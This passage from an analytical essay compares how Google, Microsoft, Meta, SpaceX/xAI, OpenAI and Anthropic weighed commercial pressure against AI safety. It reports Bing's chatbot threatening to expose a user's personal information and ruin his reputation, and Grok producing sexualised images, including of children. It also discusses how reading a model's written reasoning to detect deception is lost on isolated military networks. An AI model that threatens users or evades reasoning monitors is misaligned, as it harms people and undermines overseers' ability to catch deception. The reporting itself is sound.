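The founders' defeat did not immediately turn DeepMind into a product department. Five years after the sale, Hodson found that Google had not interfered much. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and billed Alphabet's companies £54 million for its services. It lost £282 million that year, and Alphabet covered the loss. British company filings show that DeepMind earned more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Alphabet.

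Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, describes this money as what OpenAI and Anthropic are still trying to secure. An independent lab has to persuade investors or customers to pay for its next model, and a successful product is the easiest way to do that. DeepMind could spend years on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, then let scientists use it for free. It could also announce Sparrow without needing to sell it. Hassabis later praised the sale for letting DeepMind do "pure research" without dealing with products.

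People who worked with Hassabis have said he sometimes put this freedom ahead of Google's profits. DeepMind held talks with the asset manager BlackRock about using AI for financial trading and had more than 20 people working on the idea, but he was focused on other things and the project faded. From the point of view of anyone worried about commercial pressure on labs, Google's tolerance of this made it a good parent company.

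DeepMind still had to keep its parent interested. Porat had paused Google Fiber, an internet service that would take decades to pay for itself, and AI researchers wondered privately if DeepMind would be next. The lab publicised its breakthroughs carefully and said it had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, though some insiders thought this was exaggerated. DeepMind's protection depended on Alphabet's patience, which lasted while AI research was a small expense and no rival's chatbot threatened search.

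DeepMind also did not always use its freedom to make AI development safer. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. There is no report that Google made him refuse.

### The merger and the weapons pledge

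In April 2023, a month after Bard's launch, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Google said the merger would "significantly accelerate" progress. DeepMind had been a research company with its own priorities, but the merged lab had to build the models for Google's most important products.

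Hassabis became much more powerful, because he now ran nearly all of Google's AI research. If he was right that taking part in decisions would let him influence them, this should have been the best position from which to restrain the company. But he was also responsible for catching up with OpenAI, and any delay he imposed for safety would have set back that work.

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles, removing the 2018 list of applications it would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promised in the new text "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

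Hassabis defended the revision in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. They did not mention the deleted promises, and when a reporter asked about them, a Google spokesperson pointed to the post, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey complained that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language.

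Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and required the benefits to be substantially greater. That was part of the 2018 policy, but he leaves out its list of banned uses. An employee could object to a weapons contract by showing that it was on that list. Now the employee has to convince executives who want the contract that its harms are too great, possibly without knowing what the customer will do with the technology.

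It is unclear whether Google forced this change on DeepMind, because DeepMind's own chief executive signed the explanation. He may have been defending a decision he disliked, or he may have changed his mind. His stated reason was that the world had become more dangerous, and many people who own no Google shares would accept it. But the 2014 promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even if someone at the company later found a good reason to break it.

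### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Google's safeguards still had some force. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after getting through the first selection. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner includes this episode in his essay even though it complicates his case against the company.

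Turner spent the next two months trying to prevent a broader agreement. He and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic limits on military use. Dean, Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Turner thought Pichai might give way if Dean threatened to resign, because Dean would be hard to replace.

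Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative for Google to offer the Pentagon. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A seven-member board reporting to the chief scientist would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed them by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled the board, but the AI staff would have learned of it from a yearly report. He gave the cloud division two of the seven seats and left missile defence and logistics unrestricted to make the plan easier to accept.

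This board would have been a far weaker check than the nine-member board discussed in the independence talks, because it could advise and delay but not refuse. The proposal still made no progress. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the board. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never did. Senior managers had meanwhile assured Turner that Google would not sign the kind of agreement he feared.

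Google signed the deal on the afternoon of Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). More than 560 employees had just published a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Turner, who had signed the letter, learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

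Google and the Pentagon agreed that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions about how to use the models, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

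Another term requires Google to help the government adjust the models' safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google's staff decide how strict those filters are for everyone else.

Google said it was proud to be part of a group of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). It has also said that providing commercial models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, is responsible. A company that runs an API on its own computers can check the requests for misuse. Turner doubts that Google can do this for classified projects, because classified networks have to be isolated from commercial ones. He infers that Google has supplied machines that run inside the military's own network.

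If he is right, the arrangement weakens safeguards against harmful behavior by the model as well as misuse by its users. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that text is one of the better ways to discover that a model is deceiving people. DeepMind's safety framework discusses this kind of monitoring, but Google's specialists can't do it on an isolated network, and the military may not have people trained to do it. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has arranged a substitute.

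### Who signed and who refused

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In late February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these restrictions by the end of the week. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, even in work unrelated to the military. That demand could have lost Anthropic many of its largest business customers, but he later retreated from it. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

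OpenAI announced its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said it had protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Turner considers OpenAI's restrictions weak but stronger than Google's, which he believes are not binding at all. According to Nolan, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements.

All four corporate parents in this group signed. Of the two leading independent labs, OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. That is too few companies to show that ownership made the difference, and OpenAI's decision shows that a lab can accept such terms without a parent telling it to. But a parent does change what a government can threaten. Anthropic was risking its own sales, while Google's leaders also had to consider its many other government contracts and the antitrust cases against it, which Turner listed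 in a memo predicting that Google would give in. Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher who left Google in 2023, had earlier guessed that Google dropped its weapons pledge because it feared the administration would treat it badly, though he said he had no inside information.

This is another form of reputation spillover. If a company's AI lab offends a government, all of the company's businesses can suffer, so the company has a reason to do what the government wants, whether or not that is safe. Google could have survived losing its Pentagon work more easily than Anthropic could, but it had many more businesses that the government could hurt.

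A large parent company could resist a little, as Microsoft did when it filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google did not file one, despite several memos from Turner urging its lawyers to do so. Dean signed a separate brief in a personal capacity with other AI researchers. The New York Times reported that these signatures worried some officials, who remembered that Google had abandoned a military AI project in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2026, Google knew the consequences of refusing from Anthropic's experience, and it signed with the Pentagon.

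### Resignations and a union

Turner left in June. He knew of only one other person who resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Hundreds had signed the letter, so the small number of known resignations suggests that Google was right to expect little harm from the protest. Turner was an angry participant, and he admits in his essay that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave is a guess. But Google has confirmed the agreement, and other public reporting supports his account of its terms.

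In May a group of DeepMind employees in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. She traces the campaign to the removal of the weapons pledge the year before and says the Pentagon agreement triggered it. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union should represent. Google says it is negotiating in good faith.

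Unlike a petition, a union would require management to keep meeting staff representatives after the news coverage ended, but it would not give staff a vote on contracts. Google had already refused that kind of power to DeepMind's founders, who sought it from inside the boardroom and had a valuable company to bargain with.

### The lab loses its chief executive

On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president of Google, reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Dean left the same day to start a research company with Google as a founding investor. Hassabis and Dean, the two executives Turner had asked for help, were both out of the lab's daily management a little over three months after the Pentagon agreement, though there is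 no report that either moved because of it.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the lab's independence. One called it a small step in a longer trend, and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California. The spokesperson said the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

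Some evidence supports a more innocent explanation. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu because he did not enjoy being a technology executive. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In it, Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to influence how AGI turned out, and Pichai said Hassabis would keep advising on models and research. Kavukcuoglu had also worked at DeepMind for 13 years, so he was not an outsider sent to discipline the lab.

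Even if Hassabis went willingly, the lab may have lost independence. Pichai wrote in his message that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and a Google executive told Albergotti that the change should speed up AI development. Senior managers in Google's cloud business, which sells the models to companies and governments, also welcomed the change because Kavukcuoglu had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had, according to Cyprus Mail. Hassabis had bet that having a say in Google's decisions would protect safety better than a board with legal powers, but he now advises the person who has that say.

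In the same message he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", the point at which the 2014 agreement was supposed to matter. Neither Google nor DeepMind has said publicly whether that agreement is still in force. The lab has an AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, according to Google DeepMind (2025). But the council is internal, and nothing public indicates that it could refuse an instruction from Pichai.

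## Did Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX act as Google did?

Google dominated search, and its two founders held most of its votes. Either fact might explain why it withheld LaMDA and then rushed to release Bard. Microsoft had a small search business and no controlling shareholder. Meta and SpaceX each have a controlling founder but no search engine, and SpaceX had no AI lab until February 2026. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta both tried out their flawed chatbots on ordinary users before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which suggests that a famous name and a lot of money are not enough to make a company careful.

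### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, about six weeks before Google opened Bard. The new Bing summarised search results and could hold a conversation, using technology that included OpenAI's GPT-4 model, according to Microsoft (2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

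Google dominated search, as *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) pointed out that week, and Bing had only about 3% of the market. Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in about $2 billion a year. If chatbots led people to click on fewer advertisements, Google would lose far more than Microsoft, so the replacement effect gave Microsoft almost no reason to wait. Microsoft did have a reason to protect its reputation by waiting, because it sells Windows, Office and cloud services to companies that trust it with their data, and Tay had already embarrassed it.

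Microsoft was in a hurry even before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 a vice president, John Montgomery, told the company's ethics team that chief executive Satya Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. Microsoft had just cut the team from about 30 people to seven. It dissolved the team the following March but kept a separate office that set company-wide rules for responsible AI.

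Another executive, Sam Schillace, argued for speed in an email that the New York Times later published in part. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later, because the first company to launch often wins in the long run. His email describes fairly well what Microsoft did with Bing, though it was one executive's view and not a policy.

Microsoft had some warning of the chatbot's problems before launch. During tests in India in 2022, it told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Another tester wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered questions there seemed not to know what the testers meant and asked if it was a Bing issue. The Decoder dates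 tests in India and Indonesia to November, about three months before the launch.

Microsoft staged the release, at first admitting people from a waiting list. Within a week, users were sharing messages they called "unhinged" (Pringle (2023)). *Bing Unbound* collects examples in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, demanded an apology from a user who corrected it, and threatened to expose another user's personal information and ruin his reputation. It also told people they did not love their spouses and compared itself to Hitler, according to IT Brew's *Bing’s off-the-rails ‘Sydney’ chatbot shows limits of language models* (2023).

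Microsoft said on 15 February that the chatbot could become confused in conversations of 15 or more messages. Two days later it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, as TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge* reports. The company said most people found their answer within five exchanges (Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Fixes The Bing AI Chat "Something Went Wrong" Issue* (2023)). It began raising the limits within days.

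The fix was quick and easy, which somewhat supports Schillace's view, but it also means Microsoft could have applied it before the launch if anyone had taken the complaints from India seriously. The Decoder suggested in Microsoft's defence that society may have to help develop large models to benefit from them, but that is a weak reason to expose more people to a fault that a smaller group has already reported.

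### The safety board

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In 2024 Microsoft had denied a similar allegation to the New York Times, then confirmed that small tests in India had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

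Microsoft has also cited GPT-4 as a model that went through the board's process. Both statements can be true if the board reviewed it after the Indian tests and before the wider launch. But by then people in India had used the model without knowing it. A review before first release has little value if a company can skip it for a trial.

Microsoft was less careful than OpenAI in this dispute, even though its brand and fortune gave it far more to lose from a chatbot that insulted people. It went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and partner, not its parent, so this was not a case of a parent overruling its own lab. OpenAI's caution also had limits, since it released ChatGPT to everyone that same autumn.

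The bad publicity seems to have hurt Microsoft very little. There is no sign that companies gave up Office because Bing's chatbot declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Microsoft did not gain much either, as Bing's share of search stayed close to 3% for the rest of the year. Google's executives had feared for years that a rude chatbot would damage their company, but by the time they launched Bard in March, they had seen a competitor get through such a scandal.

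### What Microsoft refuses to offer

Microsoft has been stricter on some later occasions. In April 2024 it withdrew WizardLM-2, a model that its researchers in Beijing had published without the safety board's required approval, but people who had already downloaded the model's files could keep them (Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*). Earlier that year a Microsoft engineer had asked the board of directors to investigate whether the legal department had interfered when it demanded that he take down an open letter. He had written it to warn about the risks of DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products.

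Microsoft also sells other developers' models through Azure, its cloud service. In 2025, while xAI was still independent, Microsoft reportedly limited xAI's Grok 4 to a private preview for a few business customers after serious problems appeared in early tests. The report comes from TechStory, a minor outlet, and deserves some caution. If it is right, Microsoft was stricter with a competitor's model than it had been with Bing, perhaps because its business customers would have blamed Azure for Grok's output.

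Microsoft now trains its own models under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who runs Microsoft AI. In October 2025, shortly after Sam Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer simulated erotica and that other companies would. That December he said Microsoft would stop developing a system if it might escape human control.

Refusing to offer erotica costs Microsoft little, because most of its revenue comes from employers, governments and schools, which don't want to buy it. The decision fits the theory of reputation spillover well, but it concerns embarrassing content, where that theory already predicts caution. Keeping the December promise could cost Microsoft a great deal, but Suleyman made it in an interview and did not say who would decide that a system had become too dangerous, or how.

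### Meta's demonstrations

Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on the open web in August 2022, when Google was about to let a few Americans talk to LaMDA about dogs. BlenderBot soon made antisemitic remarks. Meta defended the release but admitted that the offensive replies were painful to see (Meyer 2022, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*).

Meta followed this on 15 November with Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific texts and designed to help scientists. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that it would generate a paper with relevant references from any text a user typed (Hasnain (2022)). Galactica also produced confidently worded nonsense in the style of a scientific paper. MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, called the launch a case of hubris.

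The team paused the public demonstration on 17 November after intense criticism, but still offered the models to researchers who asked (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022)). LeCun complained that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it". ChatGPT came out 13 days later, so Meta could not have been reacting to it.

A year later, a member of the Galactica team gave a franker explanation, which Willison (2023) reproduced. Only eight people had built the model, and they were so overworked that they released a demonstration of the base model without checks, assuming that people would take it in good faith if it carried disclaimers. The account is easy to believe because developers rarely volunteer that they skipped checks. It also suggests that nobody higher up at Meta had to approve the launch, or that whoever approved it did so without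 much scrutiny. At Google, the team behind Meena could not get permission for even a limited trial.

Meta was rich enough to worry about lawsuits, and its name was at least as well known as Google's outside the technology industry. The two companies probably acted differently because they sell different products. Invented facts cast doubt on a search engine, but a bad scientific model doesn't make Instagram seem worse at showing people pictures. Meta's reputation had also suffered from years of privacy scandals, which may have left it with less to protect.

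### Llama

In February 2023 Meta offered the files of its next important model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them within about a week. That July Meta published the files of Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. It kept publishing larger versions, including one in July 2024 that competed with the best closed models of the time.

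Mark Zuckerberg explained in an open letter that year why Meta could afford to take this irreversible step. Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost nothing by giving models away, unlike companies such as OpenAI that sold access to theirs. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed models, as it had long depended on Apple's rules for phone apps.

A parent with another source of income can take a risk that would ruin a lab living on its sales. Neither the argument about brands nor the one about defending a business quite captures this effect. Other income also led Alphabet to tolerate years of unprofitable research at DeepMind. Meta's wealth did not make it hold anything back, but that doesn't mean Meta was reckless, since open models also let outside researchers look for faults, and independent labs such as Mistral have published model files too.

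By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab. It did not release the model's weights, although it said it hoped to open-source later versions.

Meta also had a commercial reason to change its mind. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025, and the company then spent billions of dollars hiring researchers to catch up. Models that cost so much are harder to give away, especially to competitors. Whatever Meta's motive, its retreat made its releases more cautious in practice, because a closed model is easier to correct.

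### Chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, invent medical facts, and help someone make the case that Black people are less intelligent than white people (Global News). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

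Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". It did not comment on the rule about demeaning people for their race, according to PC Gamer.

The Galactica team had skipped its checks, but here the reviewers had read the rules and agreed to them. A large company has lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist because it has a lot to lose. Approval from all of them looks like caution, but it can also make a bad rule harder for anyone below them to question.

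Markey (2025), a US senator, reminded Zuckerberg that he had warned him in 2023 about the danger chatbots posed to young people, and that Meta had disregarded his request at the time. Dozens of states were also already suing Meta over harm to children, in the litigation that led to the $18 billion settlement of 2026. If the threat of damages reliably made rich companies careful, Meta should have been most careful with chatbots for children.

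Zuckerberg's own wishes may be part of the explanation. Reuters reported, also in August 2025, that he had scolded product managers for being too cautious about launching digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Reuters cited unnamed people who knew about the meetings. His reported complaint is similar enough to Sergey Brin's about "nanny products" to suggest that founders who want to catch up see safety filters in a similar way.

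Meta changed its behaviour after a journalist reported the rules from a leaked document. Later that August, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers, a change its own reviewers had not brought about. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Meanwhile, Meta was reducing the number of people who did such reviews. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated problems. But according to the documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI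 safety and risks to young people.

The plan could improve reviews if it gave experts more time for difficult cases. But the team that wants to launch a product fills out the questionnaire that helps determine whether an expert sees it. A team can also unintentionally misdescribe a risk, as Galactica's overworked developers might have done.

### Grok before and after the merger

xAI was two and a half years old when SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Most of Grok's notorious failures had already happened by then.

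| Date | Event | Before or after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Grok makes false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans | Before |
| July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic replies | Before |
| 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Users flood X with sexualised images made by Grok | Before |
| 14 January 2026 | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people | Before |
| February 2026 | Ireland's data protection regulator opens an inquiry into Grok | Same month |
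| April 2026 | NBC News finds that Grok is still making sexualised images in public | After |
| May 2026 | SpaceX lists Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk to investors | After |
| November 2026 | Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX | After, largely over earlier conduct |

xAI blamed a rogue employee for the claims about South Africa, according to *xAI Blasts Off*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted at the time of the merger that the antisemitic replies and sexualised images had overshadowed Grok's technical progress.

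The images were the most serious of these failures. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph of a woman or child, tag Grok's account, and ask for a version with fewer clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction, though the low end would still be more than 18,000 images.

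Governments reacted before xAI did much. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and the prime minister told X to obey the law at once (Sky News, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop making and distributing sexualised deepfakes, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company over images of herself (Law360, 2026). Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

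No corporate parent was responsible for any of this, because xAI was still an independent lab that owned a social network.

SpaceX had a lot to lose when it became xAI's parent. It had lucrative government contracts, a growing satellite internet service and few serious competitors, whereas xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue (Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026)). It also knew that Musk's other companies could hurt it. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, because X had allegedly broken Brazilian law. SpaceX did not own X then, as it notes in the draft prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the court treated the two companies as connected because Musk controlled both. Brazil lifted its ban on X after X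 complied with the judge's order.

SpaceX's prospectus still listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among the features its products offered, though a cautious parent might have removed them after the trouble they caused. It warned investors that the modes could lead to investigations, lawsuits, angry advertisers and exclusion from some countries. US law requires such warnings, which inform investors of the danger but give users no extra protection.

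There is little evidence about Grok's behaviour after the merger, and most of it is discouraging. In a Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026) in April, journalists judged that xAI's limits had reduced the number of abusive images but not stopped them, and cited NBC News's recent finding that Grok was still producing sexualised images of actors and pop stars. Reuters had found in February that Grok would make sexualised images even when told that the person had not consented. Some or all of the February testing may have come before the merger, so SpaceX can't be blamed for those results. Nor can it be credited with the limits that helped, which xAI introduced in January, before the merger.

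Musk did not obviously soften his attitude to regulators either. In April he ignored a summons from French prosecutors who were investigating X and Grok for complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, among other suspected offences.

SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, 2026). By August it put its probable losses at $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026), a sum that also covered disputes over privacy and patents (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing would cover that amount in about nine days. Such a bill would have hurt a start-up in debt far more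 than it hurt SpaceX, because the wealth that enables a company to pay damages also makes them easier to bear. The judgment-proof argument leads one to expect the reverse.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026. Oregon named SpaceX itself as a defendant, along with X and the AI business, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The state alleges that the companies knew people could misuse Grok to make sexual images of children, yet released it without adequate testing, filters or outside evaluation. It also alleges that they promoted "Spicy" mode to stand out from competitors. The company replied that abusers had deliberately evaded its safeguards, that it had acted promptly to tighten them, and that it now screens every prompt and checks every image. No court has ruled on the allegations.

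Before SpaceX took over, reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, according to Oregon's figures. Part of the rise may reflect better detection. But fewer than a tenth of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

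SpaceX also put its own name on the lab, the opposite of what a company protecting its brand would do. It may have judged that its most important customers would not care. Rocket launch customers have few alternatives, and the Pentagon had signed an agreement to use xAI's models despite the scandal.

### Votes that outsiders cannot win

Meta's outside shareholders can't make Zuckerberg act on their complaints about chatbots for children, because he has 60.8% of the votes. If four-fifths of the other votes went to a proposal for stricter safety reviews, it would still fail, with only 31% of the total. Outside shareholders can't replace the directors either, so a director who disagrees with Zuckerberg about a launch keeps the job only as long as Zuckerberg allows it.

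Zuckerberg is not completely immune to investors, because his wealth is in Meta's shares. They lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because he was spending so much on virtual reality, and that November he cut 11,000 jobs. But investors were objecting to his spending, and they are much less likely to sell over a safety failure that doesn't affect profits. The remaining outside checks are regulators, courts and the press, which did get Meta to change its chatbots.

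SpaceX's ten-vote shares follow the structure Facebook used when it listed in 2012, as Moneywise points out, but SpaceX has added protections. Only holders of those shares can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of them. To put a proposal to a vote, other shareholders must together hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and solicit support from the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders also need 3% to sue the directors on the company's behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking in April, 3% would be worth about $52 billion. An investor who thought the board had ignored the danger of Grok's images would therefore need one of the largest fortunes in the world, or many allies, to sue or propose a vote.

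Public investors have still brought some scrutiny. SpaceX now has to disclose its legal risks and its reserves for lawsuits, which xAI never had to do as a private company. SpaceX admitted in its prospectus that it had not finished giving xAI the controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organisation. Anyone deciding whether to sue or regulate SpaceX can use these disclosures, even if shareholders can't.

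Strong founder control does not necessarily make a company careless. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Alphabet's founders used their extra votes to fund investments that took a decade to pay off, though such votes have kept failing leaders in power at other companies. A founder who wanted to hold back a dangerous model for two years could do so without fear of being fired, whereas Nadella would have to persuade a board that answers to investment funds. So far, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk have used their position mainly to push for fewer restrictions.

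Nadella also hurried, though he had no founder's votes, so taking those votes away would not be enough to make a parent cautious. Founders can also control companies whose only business is AI. Anthropic, for example, borrowed ideas for its share structure from Zuckerberg and Musk, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

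## Do labs without a parent hold back more?

OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld models several times, either because of what people might do with them or because they did not trust the models themselves. They were more open about it than Google was with LaMDA, and the dangers were usually more serious. But OpenAI has also rushed products out to get ahead of a rival, and neither company has an older business to support it if its models stop selling.

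### What the two labs withheld

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text it was given. It published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI's research partners tested how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it.

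The GPT-2 delay is good evidence of caution because OpenAI gave its reason at the start and used the time to run relevant tests. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 and had no product to sell. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. By August two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy, so a much longer delay would have protected very few people.

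Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began offering it to customers in March 2023. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it held Claude back because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

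A rival's launch therefore helped end the wait, as it did at Google. But Anthropic's stated reason for waiting fits its conduct better than Google's does. Google had said that its chatbot was not good enough, and ChatGPT's launch did not improve LaMDA. Anthropic's reason was that a release would intensify competition, and ChatGPT had already done that. However, Anthropic published this explanation only when it was starting to sell Claude, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2.

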